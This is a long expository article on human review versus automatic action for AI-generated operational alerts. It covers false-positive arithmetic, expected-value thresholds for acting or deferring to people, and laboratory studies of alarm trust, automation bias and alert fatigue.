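# Human review versus automatic action on AI-generated operational alerts

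## Operational alerts, false positives and the choice of who acts

An operational alert is an automated warning of a possible problem that needs action, such as an intruder on a computer network, a failing generator or a patient who is getting worse. People have worked with such alarms for decades. AI models now raise many of them, and some organisations also let the model's output trigger the response before anyone has looked at it.

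Suppose an engineer logs in to a dozen servers at three in the morning to repair an outage. A model processes each server's record of the logins and commands and returns a verdict of "malicious" with a confidence of 0.85. The system's response depends on its threshold, the score above which it raises an alert or acts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests a scheme in simulation in which a "malicious" verdict at 0.8 or higher triggers containment at once, a "benign" verdict closes the alert, and everything else goes to a person. Containment means cutting a computer, an account or a stretch of network off from the rest to stop a suspected attack. Under this scheme, the engineer would lose access halfway through the repair, and the outage would last longer. In the simulation, the system made a mistake of this sort when it isolated an engineer during an incident.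 Under the study's stricter threshold of 0.95, the alert would wait for a person, who could phone the engineer to check.

Factories, power plants, hospitals, air and missile defence, and earthquake warning systems all turn sensor readings into a score and the score into an action. They differ widely in how long a response can wait and how much damage a wrong one does. Much of the best evidence comes from alarms simpler than today's AI models. The arithmetic of false alarms is the same for both, but people may respond differently to the two. All these sectors need to work out when it is justified to act on an alert that nobody has checked, how operators can learn to handle false positives without missing real events, and which technical and legal limits keep a small model error from disrupting a whole operation.

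### Why most alerts can be false

Each check a system makes has one of four outcomes. A true alert is one with a real condition behind it. A false positive, or false alarm, is an alert with nothing behind it. Correct silence, by far the most common outcome, is the absence of an alert when there is no real condition. A miss is a real condition that raises no alert, or one whose alert somebody dismisses. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that before the data breach at the retailer Target, security tools raised alerts that the security team failed to heed.

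Engineers usually describe a detector by its detection rate (the share of real events that raise an alert) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that raise one). The person on duty instead experiences its precision, the share of alerts that are true. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all checked cases in which the condition occurs.

Suppose a system makes a million checks, 100 of which concern real events. It detects 99% of the real events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

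| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 99 true alerts | 1 miss | 100 |
| Harmless case | about 1,000 false positives | about 998,900 correct silences | 999,900 |

The system gives the right answer in 99.9% of its checks. Yet only 99 of its roughly 1,100 alerts are true, a precision of about 9%. With $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

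$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

A detector that caught every real event would add only one true alert here and leave precision at 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to about 50%, and a tenfold rise in the number of real events would have the same effect. Because precision depends on the base rate, a detector can do well in a trial and badly on site. At a site with 10 real events per million checks, this system's precision would fall to about 1%.

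*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alerts to be true. At 1 in 1,000, the staff would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson assumed that an operator could tolerate half the alerts being false, but thought this was generous because studies of plant control rooms suggested that most operators would already have stopped trusting the system at that rate. No comparable experiments existed for computer security at the time.

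Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also suppresses some true ones. A confidence of 0.8 is only as informative as the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If developers calibrated the model on test data in which half the cases were attacks, its confidence will be far too high on a network where attacks are rare. Even good calibration can deteriorate as live data become less like the training data, a process called drift.

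Real alert streams look at least as lopsided as Axelsson's hypothetical one. Yang and colleagues obtained 115 million network alerts, raised between 2018 and 2022, from the security operations centre (the team that monitors an organisation's computers for attacks) at a supercomputing institute in Illinois. The nine-person team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack. This figure is a share of alerts, so it corresponds to precision, not the base rate in the worked example.

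Most of the other 99.99% were not mistakes. At least 27% of the alerts concerned real attacks that failed, and another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches an event that has an innocent explanation. For example, a rule might flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it. Whether to count such alerts as false positives depends on the action they would trigger. A failed attempt to guess passwords is a good reason to block the outside address it came from, but not to shut down the server it targeted. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which action the alerts are supposed to justify.

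Raw alert counts are also misleading. In November 2021 an attacker got into one of the Illinois servers at 3:42 a.m. through a misconfigured database, downloaded three files two minutes later and began scanning other machines. The incident set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. The network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The data come from a single centre with an unusually open network, so the percentages will not carry over to a bank or a hospital, but the general pattern of many alerts alongside some missed attacks probably will.

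### Four ways to involve a person

The most cautious arrangement is for a person to approve each action before it happens. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes this for medium-risk events, where software assembles the evidence and recommends a response, and an administrator approves or rejects it. According to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)*, the company's email security product also requires approval by default, although administrators can now choose certain actions to run unattended. Approval takes labour. If the million checks in the worked example happened in one day, and each alert took five minutes to examine, reviewing the alerts would take more than 90 hours. A real attack also continues until someone is available to approve the response.

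A veto reverses that default, so the system announces an action and carries it out unless a person objects within a set time. The person can stop a mistake only if they read the notice and understand the alert before the time runs out.

Under another arrangement, the system acts at once and a person reviews the action afterwards. Microsoft's product for protecting computers offers this as "full automation". The software removes what it judges malicious, lists the action in a history and lets staff undo it. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends this setting, which is the default for accounts created since August 2020 unless the customer has defined device groups. In *Automation defaults are changing*, a post on the company's blog, israelcohen (2021) announced that full automation would also become the default for existing customers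 who had opted into public previews, replacing a default that required approval for any remediation. Many customers presumably never change the default, so the vendor in effect decides for them whether the software can act without approval.

Finally, the system can act without review, which is sensible for some tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on autonomy in software security, allows this for merging duplicate alerts, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. For blocking a network address, it recommends a block that expires automatically, a person who can halt the system, and a later audit of a sample of the actions. The system may isolate a production machine automatically only if the organisation has tested the automatic restoration. Otherwise, each isolation needs approval. The paper bases these recommendations on design arguments, not new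 experiments. They show why autonomy should be decided for each action rather than for the whole system, since the same system performs some actions that need a person and others that don't.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between these arrangements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that most disputes about human oversight are really about whether a person approves each action or supervises a stream of them. Used strictly, human review means a check by a person who can stop the action before it takes effect, which covers approval and also a veto that somebody has time to use. Inspection afterwards can repair damage and improve the model, but by then the engineer in the opening example has already lost access. That loss resulted from automatic action, meaning a response carried out before any person had checked the alert.

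### Closing an alert is also a decision

When a system dismisses an alert automatically, it makes a decision without a person, just as it does when it blocks an account or stops a machine. Discussions of automatic action tend to concentrate on blocking and stopping. Automatic dismissal is easier to overlook because nothing visible happens.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that sit between the detectors and the analysts' queue and pass or suppress each alert. Designers try to suppress as many alerts as they can while keeping the share of true alerts lost below a limit, typically 2% in working systems. A false positive that gets through wastes some of an analyst's time, but the damage from a suppressed true alert has no clear upper bound.

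If such a filter removes 90% of the false positives and 2% of the true alerts in the worked example, the queue shrinks from about 1,100 alerts to about 200, and precision rises from 9% to nearly 50%. An analyst would quickly notice the improvement, but not the two real events that the filter closed, in addition to the one the detector had already missed. A tired person might have dismissed those two alerts anyway, so the filter's misses should be compared with those of people working through the full queue. That comparison requires somebody to inspect a sample of the closed alerts.

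### Detecting, diagnosing, deciding and acting

The older ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank gave automation a single ranking, from fully manual to fully automatic. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation by function. Automation can acquire information, analyse it, select a decision and carry it out, and a designer can set a different level for each function. For alerts, these functions amount to detecting, diagnosing, deciding and acting.

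The Illinois centre shows how the levels can differ within one organisation. In the November 2021 break-in, software detected the traffic and partly diagnosed it, using rules that labelled it as scanning or password guessing. Analysts finished the diagnosis by confirming that a downloaded file was malicious, decided what to do, and cut off traffic to and from the server. For another subset of alerts, the centre has since 2020 used a router that blocks the associated addresses in real time with no person involved, so the machine performs all four functions. In industrial maintenance, automation often stops much earlier. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives a fictional example in which a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, leaving the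 operations team plenty of time to decide on a repair.

An administrator may approve a block that then fails because of a firewall error. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* therefore records the approval separately from the technical result. Without both records, a later investigator could mistake the firewall error for the administrator's refusal to approve the block.

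The split matters most when reading a claim that a model has improved. Better diagnosis raises precision, but whether the system should also decide and act depends on how much harm a wrong action would do compared with waiting for a person, which accuracy figures don't measure. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. An analyst who once searched for intruders may now spend the day approving or rejecting a model's suggestions, about ten in eleven of which would be false at the rates in the worked example. Someone skilled at searching may not be skilled at this kind of review.

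## The expected costs of acting at once and of waiting for a person

Wrong actions and late actions both do harm, and the choice between risking one or the other can partly be calculated. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed making it by expected value, the average result of a choice with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Their criterion for assigning failure detection to a person or to automation requires the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

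In symbols, let $b$ be the base rate, $M$ a miss rate and $F$ a false-positive rate, with the subscript $h$ for the human and $a$ for the automation. $B$ is what a response to a real failure saves and $C$ is what a response to a false one costs, both compared with doing nothing. Automation has the better average result when

$$b\,(M_h - M_a)\,B > (1-b)\,(F_a - F_h)\,C$$

The left side is the value of the extra failures the automation catches, and the right side is the cost of its extra false alarms. Suppose one check in 1,000 concerns a real failure. A technician misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless checks, while the automation misses 1% of failures but raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless checks. The automation is better only if $B$ is more than about 47 times $C$, because harmless checks outnumber failures 999 to one.

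Sheridan and Parasuraman treat the costs and benefits as the same whether a person or a machine makes the decision. That suits a comparison of two detectors, but a person usually takes longer than software, and a correct response that comes late may save much less. With most alerts, the machine has also already done the detecting, and the remaining question is whether a person should check its work before any action.

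### The probability at which acting pays

Take a single alert and let $p$ be the probability that it is true. Acting on it saves $B$ with probability $p$ and costs $C$ with probability $1-p$. Doing nothing counts as zero, because $B$ already includes the harm that the action prevents. Acting is therefore worth $pB-(1-p)C$ on average, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a right action prevents nine times as much harm as a wrong one causes, acting is worthwhile on average whenever the probability that the action is right exceeds 10%. That threshold rises to 90% if a wrong action causes nine times as much harm as a right one prevents.

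The formula can be solved for the loss ratios that would justify the two containment thresholds in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. If the confidence were well calibrated and doing nothing were the only alternative, 0.8 would be the right threshold when a wrongful isolation causes four times the loss that a correct one prevents, and 0.95 would be right when it causes 19 times that loss.

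Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, which assigns a value to each of four outcomes: treated or untreated, with or without the disease. $B$ is then how much treatment helps a sick patient, and $C$ is how much it harms a healthy one.

### What a review is worth

A person who checks the alert before the action adds four quantities:

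- $r$ is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops.
- $m$ is the share of true alerts that the reviewer wrongly dismisses.
- $k$ is the cost of the review itself, mostly the reviewer's time.
- $B(t)$ is what a right action still saves after a delay of length $t$.

With review, a true alert yields $(1-m)B(t)$ on average, a false one costs $(1-r)C$, and every alert costs $k$. Subtracting the value of acting at once leaves the value of the review:

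$$(1-p)\,r\,C \;-\; p\,[\,B-(1-m)\,B(t)\,] \;-\; k$$

The first term is the harm from wrong actions that the reviewer prevents. The second is the benefit lost through delay and mistaken dismissals. Review is better than acting at once when the whole expression is positive.

The two invented cases below have the same reviewer, who stops 90% of wrong actions, dismisses 5% of true alerts and costs 1 unit per review. In the first, software seems to be encrypting a company's files, and isolating the computer would stop it. In the second, a model issues an alert for a developing fault in a generator, and an unnecessary shutdown would be very expensive.

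| | File encryption | Generator fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the alert is true, $p$ | 50% | 85% |
| Benefit of a right action now, $B$ | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit after the wait, $B(t)$ | 10 | 98 |
| Cost of a wrong action, $C$ | 10 | 400 |
| Average value of acting at once | 45 | 25 |
| Average value of reviewing first | 3 | 72 |

A better reviewer would hardly help in the encryption case. Even a free reviewer who never made a mistake would raise the value of reviewing only to 5, because most of the files would be lost by the time the review ended. In the generator case, the alert is above the 80% threshold at which acting becomes better than doing nothing, but reviewing it first still nearly triples the average result.

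Review also has to be better than closing the alert. Pauker and Kassirer used two further thresholds for the equivalent medical decision, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies to tuberculosis. Below the lower threshold, the doctor rules the disease out without a test. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without a test. Testing makes sense only in between, and this band narrows as the test gets less accurate. For the generator, the band is wide, with review the best choice whenever the probability of a real fault is between about 31% and 98%. For the encryption alert, there is no band, so the company should isolate the computer if the probability is above about 9% and otherwise leave it alone. In a fast enough emergency, review can be worse than both alternatives at every probability, even though people tend to think of it as the safe middle course.

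### Authority that shifts as time runs out

In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Toshiyuki Inagaki (1995) used a probability model to argue against the principle that a human must always be in control. The model allowed for operators who distrust warnings or misread the situation, and for a process that keeps changing while they think. Under those conditions, no fixed division of responsibility between human and computer was always best.

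Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, applies the idea to an engine failure during take-off. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1 and otherwise to continue. A pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge whether it is real, decide, and begin to brake. The model includes false alerts, misunderstandings and hesitation. Under this model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. Close to V1, if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed, the computer should decide. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

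In the notation above, $B(t)$ falls sharply as the aircraft accelerates. A designer can try to shorten $t$ before taking the decision away from the pilot. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it when there is little time to do so. Displaying "Go" or "Abort" removes that step, but in experiments that Inagaki describes, better displays alone gave less accurate decisions than shifting authority between pilot and computer.

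Cars present the same trade-off. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a system that warns a driver to brake with one that brakes automatically. Both systems must detect the danger and detect that the driver has not reacted, but a warning works only if the driver then responds. If each detection is correct 95% of the time and drivers respond to 70% of warnings, automatic braking prevents about 90% of the accidents and warnings prevent about 63%. Both systems mistake a safe road for a dangerous one equally often, but a mistaken warning is annoying, whereas mistaken emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision.

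The computer could reduce these mistakes by gathering evidence for longer. Automatic braking can wait because it can act at the last moment, but a driver who gets a later warning has less time to react. Inagaki describes a compromise used in combat aircraft, where the computer first gives a "pull up" warning and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond.

### How a small rise in false positives reverses the choice

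An organisation may do this calculation correctly and then find that $p$ has changed. For example, the earlier detector, which catches 99 of the 100 real events in a million checks, might block an outside address on every alert. If a wrong block costs 1 unit and a right one saves 20, acting at once is worthwhile when precision is above 4.8%. A reviewer would stop 95% of the wrong blocks, dismiss 5% of the true alerts and cost 0.05 units per alert, and the delay would halve the benefit of a right block.

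If the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, perhaps because a software update has changed normal traffic, the detector is still right in 99.4% of its checks, down from 99.9%.

| Per million checks | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 99 | 99 |
| False positives | about 1,000 | about 6,000 |
| Precision | 9% | 1.6% |
| Value of acting at once | +980 | −4,020 |
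| Value of reviewing first | +836 | +336 |
| Value of closing every alert | 0 | 0 |

As the false-positive rate rises, acting at once goes from the best choice to by far the worst. It falls behind review at a rate of about 0.12% and becomes a net loss just below 0.2%. Losing half a percentage point of accuracy, which would look small in a test report, adds about 5,000 wrong blocks per million checks. The number of true alerts stays the same, so a team that tracks only the attacks it catches would see no change. To notice the drift, it would have to check a sample of its automatic blocks and recalculate the precision.

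The precision figure is also an average over all the alerts. If high-scoring alerts are true far more often than the rest, the organisation can act on those at once and review the others. It then needs a separate estimate of $p$ for each range of scores, and drift may affect the ranges differently.

### When there are too few reviewers

The +336 for reviewing in the right-hand column is realistic only if the organisation can always hire another reviewer at the usual price, because $k$ is fixed. At five minutes an alert, 6,100 alerts take more than 500 hours to review. If the million checks happened in a day, the organisation would need over 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

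Research on "learning to defer" studies systems that handle some cases themselves and pass others to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue to the problem. Their system should pass a case to an expert only if the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra delay to the cases behind it. Total waiting grows faster than the queue. If experts finish one case per period and nothing new arrives, doubling the queue from 10 cases to 20 raises total waiting from 55 case-periods to 210. A doubtful alert may therefore be worth sending to a person when the queue is short but not when it is long.

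Saketos and colleagues also point out that such a system learns whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the case. If a few early successes make the model look more reliable than it is, the system stops sending similar cases to experts and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest reliability consistent with the evidence so far, which sends more cases to people at first. The same problem seems especially likely with automatic closure, where mistakes are easy to overlook. The researchers tested the algorithm on mathematics and medical questions, with experts who were always right, so its performance on live alerts is unknown.

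In fraud detection, staffing often determines how many alerts a model can raise. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) studies a setting where a model screens every application and people see only the ones it flags. The study sets the model to flag 5% or 15% of legitimate applications and weighs the cost of rejecting an honest applicant against the cost of accepting a fraudulent one.

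*PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments, including alerts that expire before anyone reaches them. In its half-capacity scenario, three analysts receive enough alerts to keep five busy. The simulated analysts refuse 85% of the fraudulent payments they review when a thief has taken over an account, but only 55% when a fraudster has persuaded the victim to pay. In the notation above, $m$ is therefore 15% for account takeovers and 45% for payments made by persuaded victims. These rates are assumed rather than measured, but the difference is plausible because a payment that the victim authorised leaves fewer traces. If the difference is real, a short-staffed team should review the alerts where a review is most likely to improve the outcome, rather than simply those with the least certain predictions.

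### Conditions for higher autonomy

Few organisations could estimate all these quantities for every alert, so simpler conditions are useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists five that favour more autonomy in software security. Each corresponds to something in the calculation:

- **Reversibility.** If staff can quickly undo the action, $C$ is small.
- **An independent check.** A test that doesn't share the model's weaknesses can remove false alerts before the action, which raises $p$ for those that remain.
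- **A short decision window.** If the chance to act passes before a competent person could finish a review, $B(t)$ is close to zero.
- **High volume.** If reviewers have so many alerts that they approve them automatically, $r$ is close to zero and the review achieves little.
- **Delay that helps an adversary.** An attacker who uses the waiting time to spread or steal data also reduces $B(t)$.

Under the paper's rules, urgency alone does not justify automatic action. A machine may act within limits that an accountable person set in advance if the decision window is short and the action is easy to reverse or can be independently checked. If an urgent action falls outside those limits, the machine may not take it. The expected-value rule has no such prohibition, so a high enough $p$ would justify even an irreversible action that nothing can check.

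The stricter rule seems wiser where $p$ comes from a model that an attacker can manipulate, or where the event is too rare for anyone to have tested the model's confidence. But it will leave some real emergencies unanswered. The paper limits its rules to software security and leaves physical systems, where actions often can't be reversed, for separate treatment, so a missile defence or a chemical plant can't simply adopt them.

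A capable attacker is a reason to respond quickly, but also to distrust the alert. The paper allows less autonomy when an attacker can shape the model's inputs, because someone who can imitate an intrusion can make the defender isolate its own machines.

The paper hypothesizes that, when there are many alerts, auditing a sample of automatic actions will catch more mistakes than asking people to approve every action. It describes what result would refute this hypothesis, which still needs testing.

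### Where the inputs go wrong

The calculation needs a calibrated probability. Suppose the generator model reports 85% confidence, but its alerts at that level are true only 60% of the time. An immediate shutdown then has an expected loss of 100 instead of an expected gain of 25, while reviewing first still has an expected value of about 39. Review therefore protects against a badly calibrated model, at least where waiting does little harm, and a calculation that assumes $p$ is accurate omits this benefit.

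Costs are often harder to estimate than probabilities because the worst ones rarely appear in a trial. Suppose one wrong block in 100,000 cuts off something vital and costs 500,000 units. The average cost of a wrong block then rises from 1 unit to about 6, and the precision needed for automatic blocking rises from 4.8% to 23%. A trial of ten million checks would produce about 10,000 wrong blocks and most likely none of the disastrous ones. The formula also adds up the costs of alerts as if they were separate, but a faulty update can isolate 100 machines at once, which may do far more than 100 times the damage of isolating one.

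The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this independence in software testing by comparing how often a checker misses the flaws of the system it checks with how often it misses flaws from another source. The same comparison works for alerts. A reviewer might wrongly approve action on 5% of harmless cases picked at random, but on 30% of the model's own false positives, because those are the harmless cases that look most like attacks. Then $r$ would be 70% instead of 95%, and in the example with 6,000 false positives, reviewing first would go from a gain of 336 to a loss of about 1,160. Testing reviewers on random cases would hide the problem. The paper also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, since a person who has read the verdict is no longer an independent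 check.

Finally, $r$ and $m$ depend on how much the reviewer has already done. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulated image reviewers who improve as they warm up and then tire. For one set of images, the reviewers' accuracy started at 70–90%, peaked at 80–100% and eventually fell to 40–50%, below the AI classifier's accuracy of about 65%. A system that accounted for accumulated workload outperformed systems that assumed constant human accuracy, whatever share of the cases people handled. The fatigue curves were assumptions based on psychological research, so the study supports the general point more than any particular limit on workload. If reviewers do tire in this way, unnecessary reviews make later ones less reliable, a cost that $k$ does not include.

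### What expected value leaves out

Which arrangement works best depends on what is measured. Inagaki describes a simulation of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. The expected completion time was shortest when the operator had a short time to veto each automatic step, but mental workload was lowest when the system acted first and informed the operator afterwards.

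Averages also give a rare catastrophe the same weight as many small losses with the same total. A company that could not survive one wrongful shutdown may reasonably refuse a policy that would be worthwhile over a thousand years of operation. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss decision criteria other than expected value.

The sum also leaves out who gains and who loses. When a bank stops a suspicious payment, the bank and the victims of fraud benefit, but a customer whose payment was legitimate is harmed. A policy can do well overall even if most of its mistakes affect the same few people, such as engineers who work at night or customers with unusual spending habits. A patient can help decide how much an unnecessary treatment matters, but someone whose account a bank freezes rarely has any say in the value of $C$.

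People may object to automatic action even when it makes no mistakes. In Inagaki and Sheridan's driving-simulator experiments, the computer was always right. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but they were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes. The researchers suggest that people tolerate a machine that does what they have neglected to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Containment is more like the blocked lane change, since it interrupts an engineer in the middle of a task. For cars, Inagaki and Sheridan suggest a steering wheel that stiffens but that a determined driver can still turn. This gives up some safety to leave the driver in control.

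*Builder, Defender, Breaker* assigns responsibility to a named owner who sets the limits of automatic action and answers for what happens within them. Inagaki and Sheridan warn against blaming operators who had formal authority but too little time to use it. If an approval button allows only two seconds for a decision, the organisation can hold the operator responsible even though the operator had no real control.

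## Laboratory experiments on people who check alerts

The calculations above assumed a reviewer who stops 90% or 95% of wrong actions. Laboratory experiments can measure that share because the experimenter decides which alerts are false. Participants typically do one task, such as steering a marker with a joystick, while also responding to an alarm of known reliability. They stopped between about a quarter and nearly all of the false alerts and wrong recommendations. The share depended mostly on what evidence they could look at, how busy they were and how often the system had been wrong before.

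### Compliance and reliance

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer divided trust in an alarm into two behaviours. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is continuing other work when it doesn't. In theory, each depends on a different kind of error. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make alerts less believable, while misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less reassuring. If an alarm often sounds for nothing but never misses a real failure, the operator has no reason to keep checking while it is silent.

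*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment on 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. In the "false alarms" group, the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 harmless trials, so 56% of its alerts were true. In the "misses" group, the alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

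| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone tells real failures from normal readings. The false-alarm group did worse than the group with no alarm, even though its alarm caught every failure. They wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms. They also steered badly while the alarm was silent, when they could safely have ignored the gauge. False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to its rare alerts as fast as students with the perfect one.

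One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never find out about a miss. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) removed that difference in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, a stand-in for luggage screening. A red or green cue preceded each image, and feedback followed each answer, so both kinds of error were equally visible. When only 75% of the red cues were right, students stopped relying on the green ones, although 90% of those were right. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students treated the red ones, so visibility alone can't explain the asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them stop treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well.

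If this is right, the cost $C$ in the earlier calculations is too low, because a false alarm also takes attention from other work and slows the response to the next true alarm. This doesn't mean designers should always raise the threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, an aviation study, found miss-prone alerts so harmful that it considered a higher false-alarm rate justified. In the Illinois experiment, a failure stayed visible on the gauge for at least 18 seconds, so a student could still catch one the alarm had missed, but many real failures don't allow that second chance.

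Automation researchers commonly use the rule of thumb that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be better than no aid. Both faulty alarms in the Illinois experiment were right in only 60% of trials. But the rule is hard to apply to live alerts, because a detector can be right in nearly all its checks while most of its alerts are false, as in the first worked example.

### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

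People who have heard many false alarms respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured this effect in 138 students who worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% followed an all-or-none strategy.

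Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell one alarm from another. If a share $p$ of alarms is true and the operator responds to a random share $q$, the share of right decisions is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

This rises with $q$ when $p$ is above one half and falls when $p$ is below it, so the best choice is to respond to every alarm or to none. With 75% of alarms true, responding to all of them is right 75% of the time, while matching is right 62.5% of the time. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the switching point moves from one half to $C/(B+C)$, but responding to a random share of alarms still never beats the better of the two extremes. At the 9% precision of the first worked example, an analyst who matched would act on 9% of the alerts and miss about 91% of the attacks that the detector had caught.

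Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, looked more closely at individual strategies. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of the faults and sounded for 40% of the good containers. Only the base rate of faults differed between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students knew these figures but could not check the containers.

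Students responded to almost every alarm when 70% or 90% were true. When only 10% were true, they responded to about 16% by the second half of the session. On average, students appeared to match their response rate to the share of true alarms, a pattern called probability matching, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically all. Since the detector was the same throughout, a company could install one product at two sites and find that operators respond to its alarms at one and ignore them at the other, only because faults are rarer at the second site.

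Manzey and colleagues conclude that if operators can't check an alarm and more than half the alarms are true, the response may as well be automatic, because people will respond to nearly all of them anyway. Where a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, they recommend ordering operators to respond every time, as airlines already do with collision warnings. The 50% threshold reflects the experiment's scoring, which added two points for a right decision and subtracted two for a wrong one, so it wouldn't hold where misses and false alarms aren't equally bad.

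### What changes when people can see the evidence

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image of the container that always showed whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most alarms, and no student ignored 90% or more.

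The table compares their decisions with the best result available without looking, which is to respond to every alarm or to none.

| Share of alarms that were true | Right decisions with access to the evidence | Best result without looking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 90% |
| 30% | 95% | 70% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% |

The students were most accurate with the least trustworthy alarms, because they checked those. At 10% precision they must have rejected at least 97% of the false alarms. At 90% precision they accepted many alarms without checking them and did slightly worse than a machine that acted on every alarm, perhaps because they had only five seconds to start a response before the container moved on. This resembles the medical rule in the previous section, where a test is worthwhile only between two thresholds.

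Checking took time, and among students whose alarms were true half the time or less, output on the other task was about a fifth lower than in the first experiment. In a third experiment, with 60 new students, a check took about 14 seconds instead of eight, and the students checked only slightly less often. Adding another task in a fourth experiment, also with 60 students, made more difference. Of the 12 students whose alarms were true only 10% of the time, 3 ignored more than 90% of them. When 70% of alarms were true, most students usually acted without checking. Making the evidence available therefore seems to work only while reviewers have time to look at it, so an understaffed security team could still get the cry-wolf effect even with excellent evidence that is easy to open.

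The students also treated the two kinds of error differently, although they lost the same number of points for each. When 90% of alarms were true, they often accepted the 10% risk of a false alarm. When 10% were true, they checked nearly every alarm rather than take a 10% risk of a miss. The chemical-plant results suggest that people don't weigh the two errors equally, but Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, point out that designers who choose a threshold have little guidance beyond assuming equal weights.

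### Automation bias

An operator can also trust a system too much and accept its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. It leads to omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem that the system failed to report, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

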